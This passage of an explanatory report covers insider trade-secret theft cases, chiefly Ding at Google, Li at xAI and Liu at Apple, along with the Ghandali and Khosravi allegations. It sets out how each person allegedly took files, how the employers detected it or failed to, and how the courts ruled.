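Prosecutors argued that the timing of Ding's uploads matched his business dealings. He uploaded roughly 50 of the trade-secret documents in 2022, when he was dealing with Rongshu, and a second batch around the time he founded Zhisuan. In her closing argument, the prosecutor Molly Priedeman said that he uploaded more whenever potential investors wanted more technical detail, Bloomberg Government reported. The dates in the indictment fit this fairly well. The period covered by the theft charges ends on 17 April 2023, the same day that Rongshu's chief executive told an investor meeting that Ding was the company's technology chief. One matching date doesn't prove much, though, and Ding's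 lawyers said that prosecutors had no evidence he intended to use the documents for his start-up.

On 20 November 2023 Ding transferred seven per cent of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for investment. Four days later he presented the company to investors at MiraclePlus's Demo Day in Beijing. On 29 November he sent a group chat a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

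### Google detected one upload and missed the rest

Google discovered Ding's uploads in two stages, three weeks apart, and summaries of the case often merge them.

On 2 December 2023, while still in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google detected this within six days. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He then signed what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit, stating that he had searched all his devices and accounts, had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of Google's non-public information and no longer had access to any of it outside his job.

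This was false. More than 1,000 confidential files were still in his first account, and he mentioned neither them nor his two companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after 12 December, within days of signing the affidavit. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

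Another employee made Ding appear to be in California by scanning his badge at the entrance to his Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December. The employee later told Google that Ding had asked for this. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the helper as one of Ding's former interns. On the day of the last scan, Ding was in China and assured the investigator that he was staying at Google.

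The badge trick was level 1, and it was risky because Google's location check was meant to catch this mismatch. A login from a Chinese address on one of those three days should have set off an alert, but the indictment does not mention one. Google discovered the scans around 29 December by watching camera footage.

On or about the same date, Google learned that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The indictment does not state how Google learned this. Google suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past network activity. The search, 19 months after the first upload, showed the uploads from May 2022 to May 2023.

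The indictment leaves out how Ding prepared the December files, how many there were and what caught Google's attention. Without those details, there isn't enough evidence to conclude that Google's monitoring worked in December and had failed earlier only because of the Apple Notes method. Ding may have skipped the Notes step, or the transfer may have stood out because he was in China. The upload shows that Google's limits on network access from China did not block all uploads.

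Google probably had enough in its logs on 8 December to discover everything. But the order of events in the indictment suggests that it did not search the rest of Ding's history until it heard about the Beijing talk. In the meantime, he kept his network access and moved the documents from the cloud to his own machine.

Google's security staff collected his work laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched the home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and a week later executed a warrant for the contents of both personal accounts.

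### How many files did Ding take?

Published figures range from 105 documents to 14,000 files. Most of them are compatible, because they count different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | US Attorney's Office, original indictment, March 2024 | Confidential files uploaded to the first personal account |
| More than 1,000 files | U.S. Department of Justice, superseding indictment, February 2025 | The same files, after the charges had grown |
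| 105 documents | Bloomberg Government, from the trial | Documents that prosecutors said were trade secrets |
| More than 2,000 pages | U.S. Department of Justice, on the verdict | Pages of confidential information containing trade secrets |

The government said Ding transferred 1,255 documents in total, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

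Both indictments gave minimum figures, so the count of 1,255 documents is consistent with them. The number probably doubled between the first indictment and the second because investigators had more time. The FBI got its warrant for the accounts less than eight weeks before the first indictment, and the second came eleven months after the first. The 2,000 pages are probably the 105 charged documents, though the Justice Department does not say this explicitly. Those documents would then average about 20 pages each. In its coverage of the opening statements, Bloomberg Government wrote that Ding transferred over 14,000 files, but it must have meant pages.

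The most useful figure for judging how much valuable material Ding took is 105 documents, because it is the only one prosecutors had to defend before a jury. The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which of those documents they considered trade secrets. Google said the other 1,150 or so were confidential, but no jury had to decide whether they were legally trade secrets.

### The defence and the verdict

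Ding pleaded not guilty, and the trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. "You can be a bad employee," his lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jury. "That is not a crime." She said Google and the prosecutors were trying to turn the company's rules for employees into criminal law.

The defence mostly disputed that the documents were trade secrets. According to the indictment, Google restricted them to employees whose jobs required them. Ding's lawyers replied that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents. One of the lawyers, Grant Fondo, said of Google's confidentiality labels that "no one seemed to know what the system was." The defence said that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked things "Confidential" that obviously weren't, such as a picture of a cartoon.

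This was a serious argument because, if the number is right, the restriction described in the indictment can't have meant much for many of the documents. But the law requires only reasonable measures, and a company can share a document widely among its employees while still keeping it from competitors. All of Google's employees had signed an agreement to keep its information confidential.

Krsulich also argued that the documents had little value without the infrastructure on which Google had spent billions of dollars, and that knowing how Google did something was like holding one piece of a complex puzzle. Ding could not have built a supercomputer from PDFs alone, but a start-up with money still has to decide what to build. The government's expert witnesses testified that the documents would have let him "skip huge parts of the design process", which had taken Google more than ten years.

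The jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted him on all fourteen counts. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI official, called it the first conviction anywhere on AI-related economic espionage charges, but it stood for less than seven months.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

Before the trial, Ding tried to get the espionage charges dismissed, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused because the statute does not require government sponsorship or coordination, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit China's government or a body it controlled.

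Their evidence for this came mostly from the autumn of 2023. In November Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies on AI. In December he prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". A Zhisuan memo dated 14 December discussed selling to government agencies and universities. The Justice Department also said the trial evidence showed that he meant to benefit two state-controlled entities by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

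The uploads had ended in the spring. At a hearing after the trial, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. The prosecutor Casey Boome answered that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022.

Prosecutors had one act from the right period, the download to Ding's own computer in December 2023. Priedeman argued that the uploads and the download were different means of committing the same crime. The judge replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this "with a few sentences". Fondo may well be right, although the jury would still have had to believe that Ding wanted to help the government and not just sell to it.

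Law360's *USA v. Ding* recorded on 15 June that Chhabria had rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. On 29 June he let the theft convictions stand, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. On 20 August he acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts. He wrote that there was no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

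Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* adds that the judge thought the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, also say that Ding's ineptitude weakened the proof of intent. Chhabria was writing about Ding's purpose, not his technique, so the phrase is weak evidence about how hard the copying was. Still, it differs sharply from the Justice Department's description of "a calculated breach of trust" after the verdict.

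### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The punishment was light for seven counts that carried up to ten years each, and the prison term was shorter than the 18 months Levandowski got after admitting to the theft of a single document.

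On 19 October the State Department then imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two funds that MiraclePlus managed and a partnership that one of the funds owned. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law behind the sanctions, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant thefts of US trade secrets. The jury that convicted Ding was not asked whether MiraclePlus had done anything wrong, and Ding was still appealing his conviction when the sanctions were imposed.

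### The Ghandali and Khosravi case: from a messaging platform to a phone camera

The case against Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Khosravi is at a much earlier stage. Everything below about their conduct is an allegation by prosecutors, taken from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, which was published on the day of their arrest in February 2026. By then they had made only a first appearance in court, and the next hearing, on 20 February, was to establish who would represent them.

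All three worked on processors for mobile devices. The sisters worked at Google before moving to a business that prosecutors call Company 3, and Khosravi worked at Company 2. While at Google, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly transferred hundreds of files to channels on an outside communications platform, each named after one of the three. Soroor Ghandali allegedly sent Google files to the same channels. The files included trade secrets about processor security and cryptography. Copies later ended up on personal devices and on Khosravi's and Soroor Ghandali's work computers at other companies.

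Sending a file to a chat channel is level 0. In August 2023 Google's internal security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and Google revoked her access. The Justice Department's announcement does not give the date of her first transfer, so it is not known how long Google took to detect her.

She then signed an affidavit stating that she had shared Google's confidential information with nobody outside the company. Prosecutors say this was false, and the channels would show that if the rest of their account is right. They accuse the defendants of giving false affidavits to more than one company. Google had cut off her access at once, a firmer response than it gave Ding four months later, but this could not retrieve files that had already left the company.

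According to prosecutors, she and Khosravi next searched online for how to delete messages and other data, and for how long a phone company keeps messages "to print out for court". Over the following months the couple allegedly photographed hundreds of computer screens showing confidential information from Google and Company 2. The night before they travelled to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs with her phone of Khosravi's work screen, which showed Company 2's trade secrets. In Iran, those photographs were opened on a personal device associated with her, and Khosravi opened other Company 2 secrets.

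Photographing a screen takes no technical skill, but it leaves very little evidence for the owner of the trade secrets to find. Company 2 could at best have recorded that Khosravi, an employee, opened some documents. The photographs went onto a phone that the company could not monitor. Prosecutors say the defendants chose this method to avoid detection, which would make it level 1 (alleged).

That explanation fits Company 2's documents better than Google's, because the couple already had Google's files on their own devices, where Google could not see what they did with them. They may have wanted to get rid of the files but keep the contents, since prosecutors also accuse the defendants of destroying files and other records.

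The charges are conspiracy to steal trade secrets, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. Obstruction carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, and each of the other charges carries a maximum of ten. Despite the trip to Iran, the announcement lists no charge of economic espionage.

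## Uploading source code to a personal account: Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI says it found Xuechen Li's upload in 17 days, even though he had tried to hide it. Google took about ten months to find Levandowski's download and 19 months to find Ding's first upload. Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and he earned a doctorate in computer science from Stanford the same year. He helped develop and train Grok, and this work gave him access to components from every part of xAI's technology.

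The upload led xAI to sue Li on 28 August 2025 and OpenAI, which had offered him a job, on 24 September. (xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, as KQED reported, but the court papers use the old name.) Judge Rita Lin handled both cases and dismissed the one against OpenAI before xAI had seen any of OpenAI's internal records. Most of what the public knows about Li's conduct therefore comes from his former employer and is still only alleged.

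### Source code, but apparently not the model's weights

xAI was vague at first about what Li had taken. In its complaint against him it described the stolen secrets as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's, which could mean almost anything. By the first hearing, on 2 September, the accusation was that he had stolen the "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). In the lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that he had uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal iCloud and GitHub accounts. That detail comes from Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's running commentary on both cases.

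Source code is the text engineers write to tell computers what to do. At an AI company it includes the programs that prepare data, run the training and deliver the model to customers. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and someone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. The code alone could save someone years of engineering, but they would still need the data, the chips and a great deal of money to train a model.

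xAI named model weights in its complaint as one of the things it protects as trade secrets, so a reader could easily assume that Li took them. But xAI did not allege that he did. Weights are also missing from Beck Reed Riden's list of the secrets that xAI identified in its amended complaint against OpenAI. The closest thing to them is a slide that Li prepared for an OpenAI interview, which xAI said gave details of its "checkpoints". A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training, but a slide about checkpoints does not contain the weights.

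### From the upload to the lawsuit

The dates below are xAI's, except for the FBI search, which Li's lawyers described in court filings, according to Beck Reed Riden.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Li copies files from his work laptop to storage that he controls |
| 28 July | He resigns |
| 1 August | On his last day, he signs a certificate stating that he has returned all of xAI's documents |
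| 11 August | xAI finds the upload in its security logs and emails him a demand letter; he changes the password on the account |
| 14 and 15 August | With his lawyer present, he admits taking the files and trying to hide it |
| 18 August | He signs an agreement that lets xAI's investigators copy his devices and accounts |
| 27 August | FBI agents search his home, car and hotel room |
| 28 August | xAI sues him |

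xAI made a lot of the money involved. It had arranged for Li to sell about $7 million of his shares that summer, and the last $2.2 million reached him on the day of the upload. This makes Li look ungrateful, but it doesn't explain what he wanted the code for.

The date of his job offer matters more, and the two companies disagree about it. xAI said that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI before he resigned, with a start date of 19 August. According to Beck Reed Riden, OpenAI told the court that it made the offer on 28 July and that he accepted by 1 August. If OpenAI is right, Li copied the code three days before he had an offer, though he may well have expected one.

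Li needed access to the code for his job, and uploading files to a personal account is ordinary computer use, so both steps are level 0 on the skill scale.

### What Li did to hide the upload

xAI alleged that Li renamed the files and compressed them before uploading them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. According to xAI, he admitted to all of this at the August meetings except deleting the browser history, which the company did not list among his admissions.

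Renaming can defeat a DLP rule that looks for particular file names, but not one that examines the files' contents. It is level 1 if Li did it to get past such a rule. Compression is harder to grade. It packs many files into one smaller file, which may hide their names and contents from software that doesn't open compressed files. But people also compress large folders to upload them faster, so compression by itself could be level 0. xAI did not allege that Li encrypted the compressed file or locked it with a password, which would have hidden the contents better.

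Browser history would have shown which websites Li visited, perhaps including the one he uploaded the files to. The laptop's system logs might have shown which programs he ran and which devices he connected. Deleting the logs takes slightly more knowledge than clearing browser history, but any engineer could look up how to do it, so this alleged step is also level 1.

xAI's staff found the upload after Li had deleted these records, probably because the company had another copy that he could not reach. A laptop's history and logs are files on its own disk, and a user with enough control over the laptop can remove them. But security software normally makes its own record of a transfer as it happens and sends it to the employer's server, where deleting files from the laptop does not affect it. Deletion would help only if the software kept its records on the laptop alone, or if the employee stopped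 it before it sent them. xAI did not name its software or explain where it stored the logs, so the existence of a second copy is an inference. Levandowski ran into the same problem when reinstalling his laptop's operating system left Google's logs intact.

xAI described the software as designed to detect and prevent exfiltration. It did not prevent this upload, and xAI attributed the discovery to a routine review of the logs, not to an alert. The renaming and compression may have stopped the software from raising an alarm, or it may not have had a rule that covered the upload. Either way, Li had time to resign, work out his last four days and leave.

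The steps he allegedly took after the demand letter arrived required almost no technical skill and seem to have worked much better. Under the agreement of 18 August, he was supposed to hand over the passwords to his accounts. xAI said he had changed the password to the most important account a week earlier and left the new one off his list. When its investigators examined the devices he had handed over, they found other accounts he had not disclosed, including some to which he had uploaded xAI material. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts.

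It is less believable that Li forgot several recently used accounts than that he forgot a new password, but only xAI has described this exchange publicly. If its description is accurate, changing a password protected the contents of the upload better than all the earlier attempts to hide it. xAI could tell from its logs that files had left the laptop, but not what was in a private account in August or whether anyone else had opened it. The FBI got the contents of Ding's accounts with a search warrant, which a company cannot obtain.

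### The exit certificate

On his first day at xAI, Li had signed a confidentiality agreement requiring him to return the company's information when he left. In the exit certificate, which xAI calls a termination certification, he stated that he had searched diligently for xAI's documents, including code, and returned them all. He also agreed that if he had used a personal computer or server for confidential information, he would give xAI a copy, delete his own and let the company check.

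xAI did not suspect Li when it gave him this certificate on 1 August. It was a form that xAI could require of any departing employee, whereas Ding and Samaneh Ghandali signed their affidavits in the Google cases after Google had noticed something wrong. If Li had the code in a personal account, as xAI alleges, his statement was false when he signed it.

xAI said that Li used the certificate to lull it into a false sense of security, and that it let him leave without further investigation because it trusted him. It had a legal reason to argue this. One of its claims against Li was for fraud, and a company that sues for fraud normally has to show that it relied on the lie. But the argument also amounts to an admission that xAI did not check. The record of the upload was three days old when Li resigned and a week old when he signed. Someone who searched the logs for a departing engineer's recent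 transfers could have found it while he still worked there.

The certificate did give xAI a clear written statement to compare with the logs, and a contract it could sue over even if a court decides that some of the files were not trade secrets.

### The restraining order and the criminal investigation

On 2 September 2025 Lin ordered Li to surrender his personal devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could search them. Li had to list every place where he had kept xAI's confidential information, provide his passwords and help reset any he had forgotten. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its information, and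 from discussing generative AI with their employees.

Lin wrote that the evidence met the requirements for a temporary restraining order. Beck Reed Riden reasonably takes this to mean that she thought xAI would probably win its trade-secret claim against Li. But the finding is not strong evidence, because Lin was editing a draft order submitted by xAI, and Bloomberg Law reported that Li's lawyer had conceded early in the hearing that Lin would issue some kind of restraining order. By contrast, Alsup made his findings about Levandowski after a real dispute over the evidence.

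The dispute at the hearing was about self-incrimination. The day before xAI sued, the FBI had searched Li's home, car, hotel room and person, and had taken three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive. The authorities had told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. His lawyers argued that a sworn list of the accounts and devices holding xAI's data would be a confession that he possessed the data and had moved it, which prosecutors could use against him. According to xAI, he had already confessed to the copying in a handwritten statement, but a list could reveal more, including who else had received the files.

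As a compromise, Lin ordered Li on 9 September to attend a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) and respond to xAI's requests, but allowed him to refuse to answer individual questions. She also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties. Because the case is civil, xAI can ask the court to assume that any answer Li withholds would have hurt him. Levandowski took the same risk less directly, since Waymo had sued only his new employer.

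The restraining order was due to expire on 7 October unless Lin extended it, and she later scheduled the hearing on a longer-lasting injunction for 2 December 2025. In a June 2026 ruling, she noted that Li had refused to say whether he shared any of xAI's trade secrets with OpenAI. Neither that ruling nor Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) mentions any criminal charge against him.

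### Eight departures and a recruiter's messages

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI was about eight engineers and executives who left xAI in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) gives 3 February as the date of the lawsuit, but OpenAI had answered it four months before that.

xAI's most serious accusation against anyone other than Li was that Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer, had copied source code to a personal device using AirDrop, Apple's tool for sending files wirelessly between nearby devices. This method is level 0. Courthouse News Service reported that one of the two engineers also took a recording of a meeting at which Elon Musk, xAI's founder, discussed the company's plans and contracts. This was presumably Fraiture, since the report distinguishes the engineer who took the recording from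 the one whose job offer OpenAI withdrew.

The claims about the other six were weaker. xAI said two had kept work chats on their own devices after leaving and later shared information from those chats with a third party. It said another had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI. It did not accuse two others of taking anything. OpenAI replied that xAI had its staff use personal messaging apps for work and sometimes kept sending company information to people who had left. If that is true, former staff having the chats looks more like a result of xAI's carelessness than theft.

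xAI's main evidence of OpenAI's involvement was a recruiter who had exchanged messages with both Li and Fraiture on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. On 24 July, the day before the upload, the recruiter sent Li a link. xAI alleged that it believed the link led to a cloud storage location, implying that OpenAI had given Li somewhere to put the code.

In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) said the link led to an ordinary recruiting portal with documents about pay and benefits, and included the recruiter's emails and a picture of the portal's contents. It said Li could not upload files to the folder or download files from it. OpenAI also denied asking for the code, receiving it or knowing that he had copied it. OpenAI's explanation of the link seems more likely than xAI's, partly because Li would not have needed storage from OpenAI to upload the code to his own accounts, as xAI alleged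 he did.

### Why an employee's theft is not automatically the new employer's

Lin first dismissed the lawsuit on 24 February 2026 and gave xAI until 17 March to try again. She accepted that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees". But xAI had sued only OpenAI, and she found nothing in the complaint about what OpenAI itself had done.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an engineer who copies secret code in breach of a duty of confidentiality may have misappropriated it at that moment, even if nobody else ever sees it. To hold the engineer's next employer liable, the owner has to show that the employer encouraged the theft, or that it acquired, disclosed or used the secret when it knew or should have known that someone had obtained or shared it improperly. An employer can also be responsible for what its staff do as part of their jobs, but neither Li nor Fraiture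 worked for OpenAI when he copied the files. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) reported that xAI offered no evidence that former employees had used its secrets at OpenAI.

Lin did not think the timing and the Signal messages were enough to suggest encouragement. People who change jobs talk to recruiters, and many now do it on encrypted apps. She also worried that hiring from competitors would become very risky if a company were liable for whatever a recruit had copied before arriving, even if the company never used the material.

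xAI was in an awkward position with both engineers. Li allegedly kept the code, but he never worked at OpenAI, which withdrew his offer. Fraiture did work at OpenAI, but by OpenAI's summary of the original complaint, xAI itself alleged that he had deleted the code before leaving xAI. Beck Reed Riden argues that xAI's early success against Li hurt its second case. The restraining order kept him away from OpenAI, so xAI could not plausibly claim that he had used its code there.

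In an earlier post, the firm reported that xAI had alleged that Li opened his accounts from OpenAI's network and that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own systems, but in a later post it said that xAI never alleged that OpenAI had received or incorporated anything. Lin's ruling supports the later account, since she found no factual allegations that former employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

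At the hearing, xAI's lawyers objected that they could not get evidence of encouragement until the court let them see OpenAI's records. xAI then asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence from other litigation. Lin refused on 9 March because a company is supposed to investigate before it sues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

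Her position is standard, but it makes things difficult for the owner of a stolen secret. Waymo could point to a circuit board drawing that a supplier had sent it by mistake, but a training method leaves no such visible evidence in a chatbot. Beck Reed Riden points out that AI developers admit they don't fully understand how their own models work, and argues that it may be impossible to tell whether a secret was used without deep access to the new employer's systems, training data and development history. That access would give the owner a better chance, because engineers can compare two sets of source code and they keep records of how they train models, even though nobody may be able to say which line of code made a model better at mathematics. xAI's problem was getting access to OpenAI's code and records.

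### The interview presentation

xAI's last version of the complaint, filed in March 2026, concentrated on Li's interviews. He had been working on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and on other training that comes after a model has learned from its initial data. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in these areas and recruited him for that reason. OpenAI typically asked candidates to give a presentation on a past project, and Li's was about Grok 4.

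According to xAI, Li's slides covered its training recipes, the methods that had worked best and the problems it had met. The first page was marked "confidential material", and an xAI engineer confirmed that the slides disclosed several trade secrets. A talk like this could reveal valuable information without any special technique, and data-loss-prevention (DLP) software that monitors file transfers would not record what Li said.

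Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend the complaint. She wrote in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) that asking candidates about previous work is routine and is not the same as asking for secrets. The allegations also left unclear how much detail Li had gone into. xAI had not filed the slides with the court or alleged that Li had displayed them.

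Lin also found the confidentiality label unpersuasive. Li might have used the slides as private notes. If the interviewers did see the label, they could have thought it referred to his agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment confidential. And much confidential information is sensitive without being a trade secret. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which the biotechnology company Genentech alleged that a rival had received a report with Genentech's name and "Confidential" on the cover, along with a warning not to show it to others.

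The second explanation is a little strained, because the slides mentioned xAI and Grok in several places. But xAI could have resolved much of the uncertainty by giving the judge the slides. Without them, she had only xAI's description of what an interviewer might have learned.

She added that xAI would have lost even if the interviewers had recognised the secrets, because acquiring a secret under the Act requires some active effort to get it, and xAI had alleged only that OpenAI's staff had listened. Using what they heard would be different, but xAI had not alleged that they did. Li's refusal to say whether he had shared secrets made no difference, because it might suggest that he had shared them, but not that OpenAI knew that it was hearing secrets.

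On the motion to dismiss, Lin decided only that the facts alleged would not be enough even if they were true. The ruling does not establish whether any of xAI's secrets reached OpenAI. Apple has also sued OpenAI, so the distinction between an employee's conduct and a new employer's matters to the company beyond this case.

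## Using access that outlasts the job: Chang Liu, Apple and OpenAI

Apple accuses Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who worked on the iPhone, of copying its files after he had left the company. Levandowski and Ding copied files while they still worked for the companies that owned them, as Li allegedly did. Liu's last day at Apple was 22 January 2026, and he went to OpenAI. Apple says he found in February that he could still open its shared folders.

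On 10 July, Apple sued Liu, OpenAI, OpenAI's chief hardware officer Tang Tan, and io Products, a hardware start-up that Tan helped to found and OpenAI later bought. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations, and the trial is due to start on 19 July 2027, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Nearly everything about Liu's conduct is still an allegation.

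### How access ends, and how some of it survives

To end someone's access, an employer has to disable their login account, take back laptops, phones and badges, and remove them from shared folders and from outside services that keep their own user lists. At a large company, different departments do these jobs, and some may not start until a manager records the departure in the personnel system.

Residual access is access that remains when one of these steps fails or comes late. It usually has an ordinary cause, such as an account on an outside service that nobody remembered to close, a laptop the employee kept, or work files that synced to a personal cloud account the employer doesn't control. A less obvious cause is the token, a digital pass that a program stores after a login so that the user doesn't have to type the password every time. If the employer disables the password but the service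 doesn't cancel the token, the program can still open files.

According to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), departing employees must return their devices and badges, and Apple reminds them that they must still keep its information confidential. Apple keeps engineering files in a cloud system hosted by another company and says it disables employees' access when they leave.

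According to Apple, two of these measures failed with Liu. Apple did not get one of his laptops back, and he still had access to the cloud storage. He also ignored its requests to attend an exit interview and sign a confidentiality reminder. Apple had only the agreement Liu signed as a condition of his employment, while xAI had a signed exit certificate from Li.

### What Apple says Liu did

Within hours of leaving, Liu told Alyssa Peng, who worked at Apple until April, that he still had "another computer". Apple says he planned to use it to look up confidential information that he and Peng could discuss that evening. Within weeks he also used Peng's work laptop, which could connect to Apple's network because she was still an employee.

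Around 9 February he found that he could still get into the cloud storage. He told Peng so in a message that began "LOL" and ended "so funny". Over several weeks he allegedly downloaded dozens of files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages about work that he and others had done. Another was a presentation on how Apple makes and tests the circuit boards in its products. It listed the test equipment and the faults each piece could diagnose.

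Apple says Liu selected the dozens of files he downloaded, whereas Levandowski's 14,000 files made up a whole repository. If Apple is right, Liu's downloads are better evidence of what he wanted than Levandowski's are.

Liu also allegedly sent Peng links to project folders and told her which confidential material to study for her interview at OpenAI. Apple says he advised her on copying files "to avoid trouble with the security team" and told her to move their conversations to the messaging app LINE. She left for OpenAI on 16 April, and Apple has not sued her.

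### Did Liu exploit the bug or just notice it?

Apple's complaint can be read either way on how much skill Liu needed. In the introduction, Apple wrote that he "exploited a rare, previously unknown authentication bug", which suggests hacking skill. In the detailed account, Apple wrote that he tried to open the storage and discovered, "surprisingly", that he could. Apple does not allege that he forged a login, altered any software or probed the system for weaknesses.

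A footnote in the complaint also suggests that Liu needed little skill to get access. Apple wrote that the bug affected a few other users, and that its server logs do not appear to show any of them opening or taking confidential information. If these people had access that they never used, and perhaps never knew about, Liu probably got his without doing anything clever. Apple did not describe him taking any unusual step to get it, though it had strong reason to include one in the complaint. It is still possible that the bug worked only for someone who took such a step, and that only Liu did.

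Apple complains that Liu did not delete "the program that allowed the access". This was more likely ordinary software for opening the cloud storage, installed while he worked at Apple, than a custom tool, since Apple also says he had previously authenticated the laptop to its network. An old token that nobody cancelled would fit these facts well, but Apple has not explained the bug in enough detail to confirm this.

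Based on the complaint, Liu's access was therefore level 0 on the skill scale. Apple hadn't known about the flaw, but that isn't evidence that Liu was skilled, so it doesn't justify a rating of level 3. Keeping a laptop, borrowing a colleague's and downloading files are also level 0. Moving to LINE would be level 1 if he did it to avoid detection, as Apple alleges. The skill level of his advice to Peng on copying files is unknown because Apple did not describe the method.

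Apple had a legal reason to stress how rare the bug was. It has to prove that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and a rare bug is easier to excuse than an account that someone forgot to close. Apple sued only for trade-secret misappropriation and breach of contract, and not under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, which also allows private lawsuits.

### How Apple found out

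Apple attributes the discovery to its own investigation and gives no date. The complaint relies heavily on messages left on Apple's laptops, and the "LOL" message was on Peng's. Staff have to hand in their laptops when they leave, so Apple probably read the message after 16 April and then searched the server logs, which showed the downloads and the other affected users. If so, detection took between about nine weeks and five months. It could have been faster if Apple was able to read the laptop earlier.

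On 23 February, two weeks after Liu first got in, Apple's outside lawyer wrote to OpenAI about former employees who had kept confidential information, including an engineer named Wang. The logs must already have recorded Liu's first visits to the storage, but Apple apparently had no reason yet to look for them.

Inquisitr reported that OpenAI and both men say the lawsuit relied on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left. An iPhone user's messages can appear on any Mac signed in to the same account, so Apple could have come across them without intercepting anything. In late January, a colleague was using Liu's old laptop, and Liu told the colleague to sign out of his iMessage account because material from his new company might show up there. The colleague signed out of Liu's iCloud account on 30 January, before the "LOL" message, so that laptop probably wasn't the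 source. Peng's laptop could have been the source if Liu had signed in on it.

### The messages from Apple's own staff

OpenAI replied on 3 August with an open letter, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), and published messages between Liu and people at Apple. The messages show that Apple's staff kept asking him for help for six weeks after he left. The table lists them alongside Apple's allegations, with the times converted to California dates.

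| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Liu's last day; he tells Peng about the other computer | Apple |
| 22 and 23 January | A colleague copies Liu's work files so that the team can keep them | Messages |
| 26 January | The colleague asks what the team had decided about a part, and Liu explains | Messages |
| 9 February | Liu finds that the cloud storage still works | Apple |
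| 13 February | The colleague asks about a design and appears to send Liu an Apple schematic | Messages |
| 5 March | Liu tells the colleague which team folder to look in and whom to contact | Messages |
| 16 April | Peng leaves for OpenAI | Apple |

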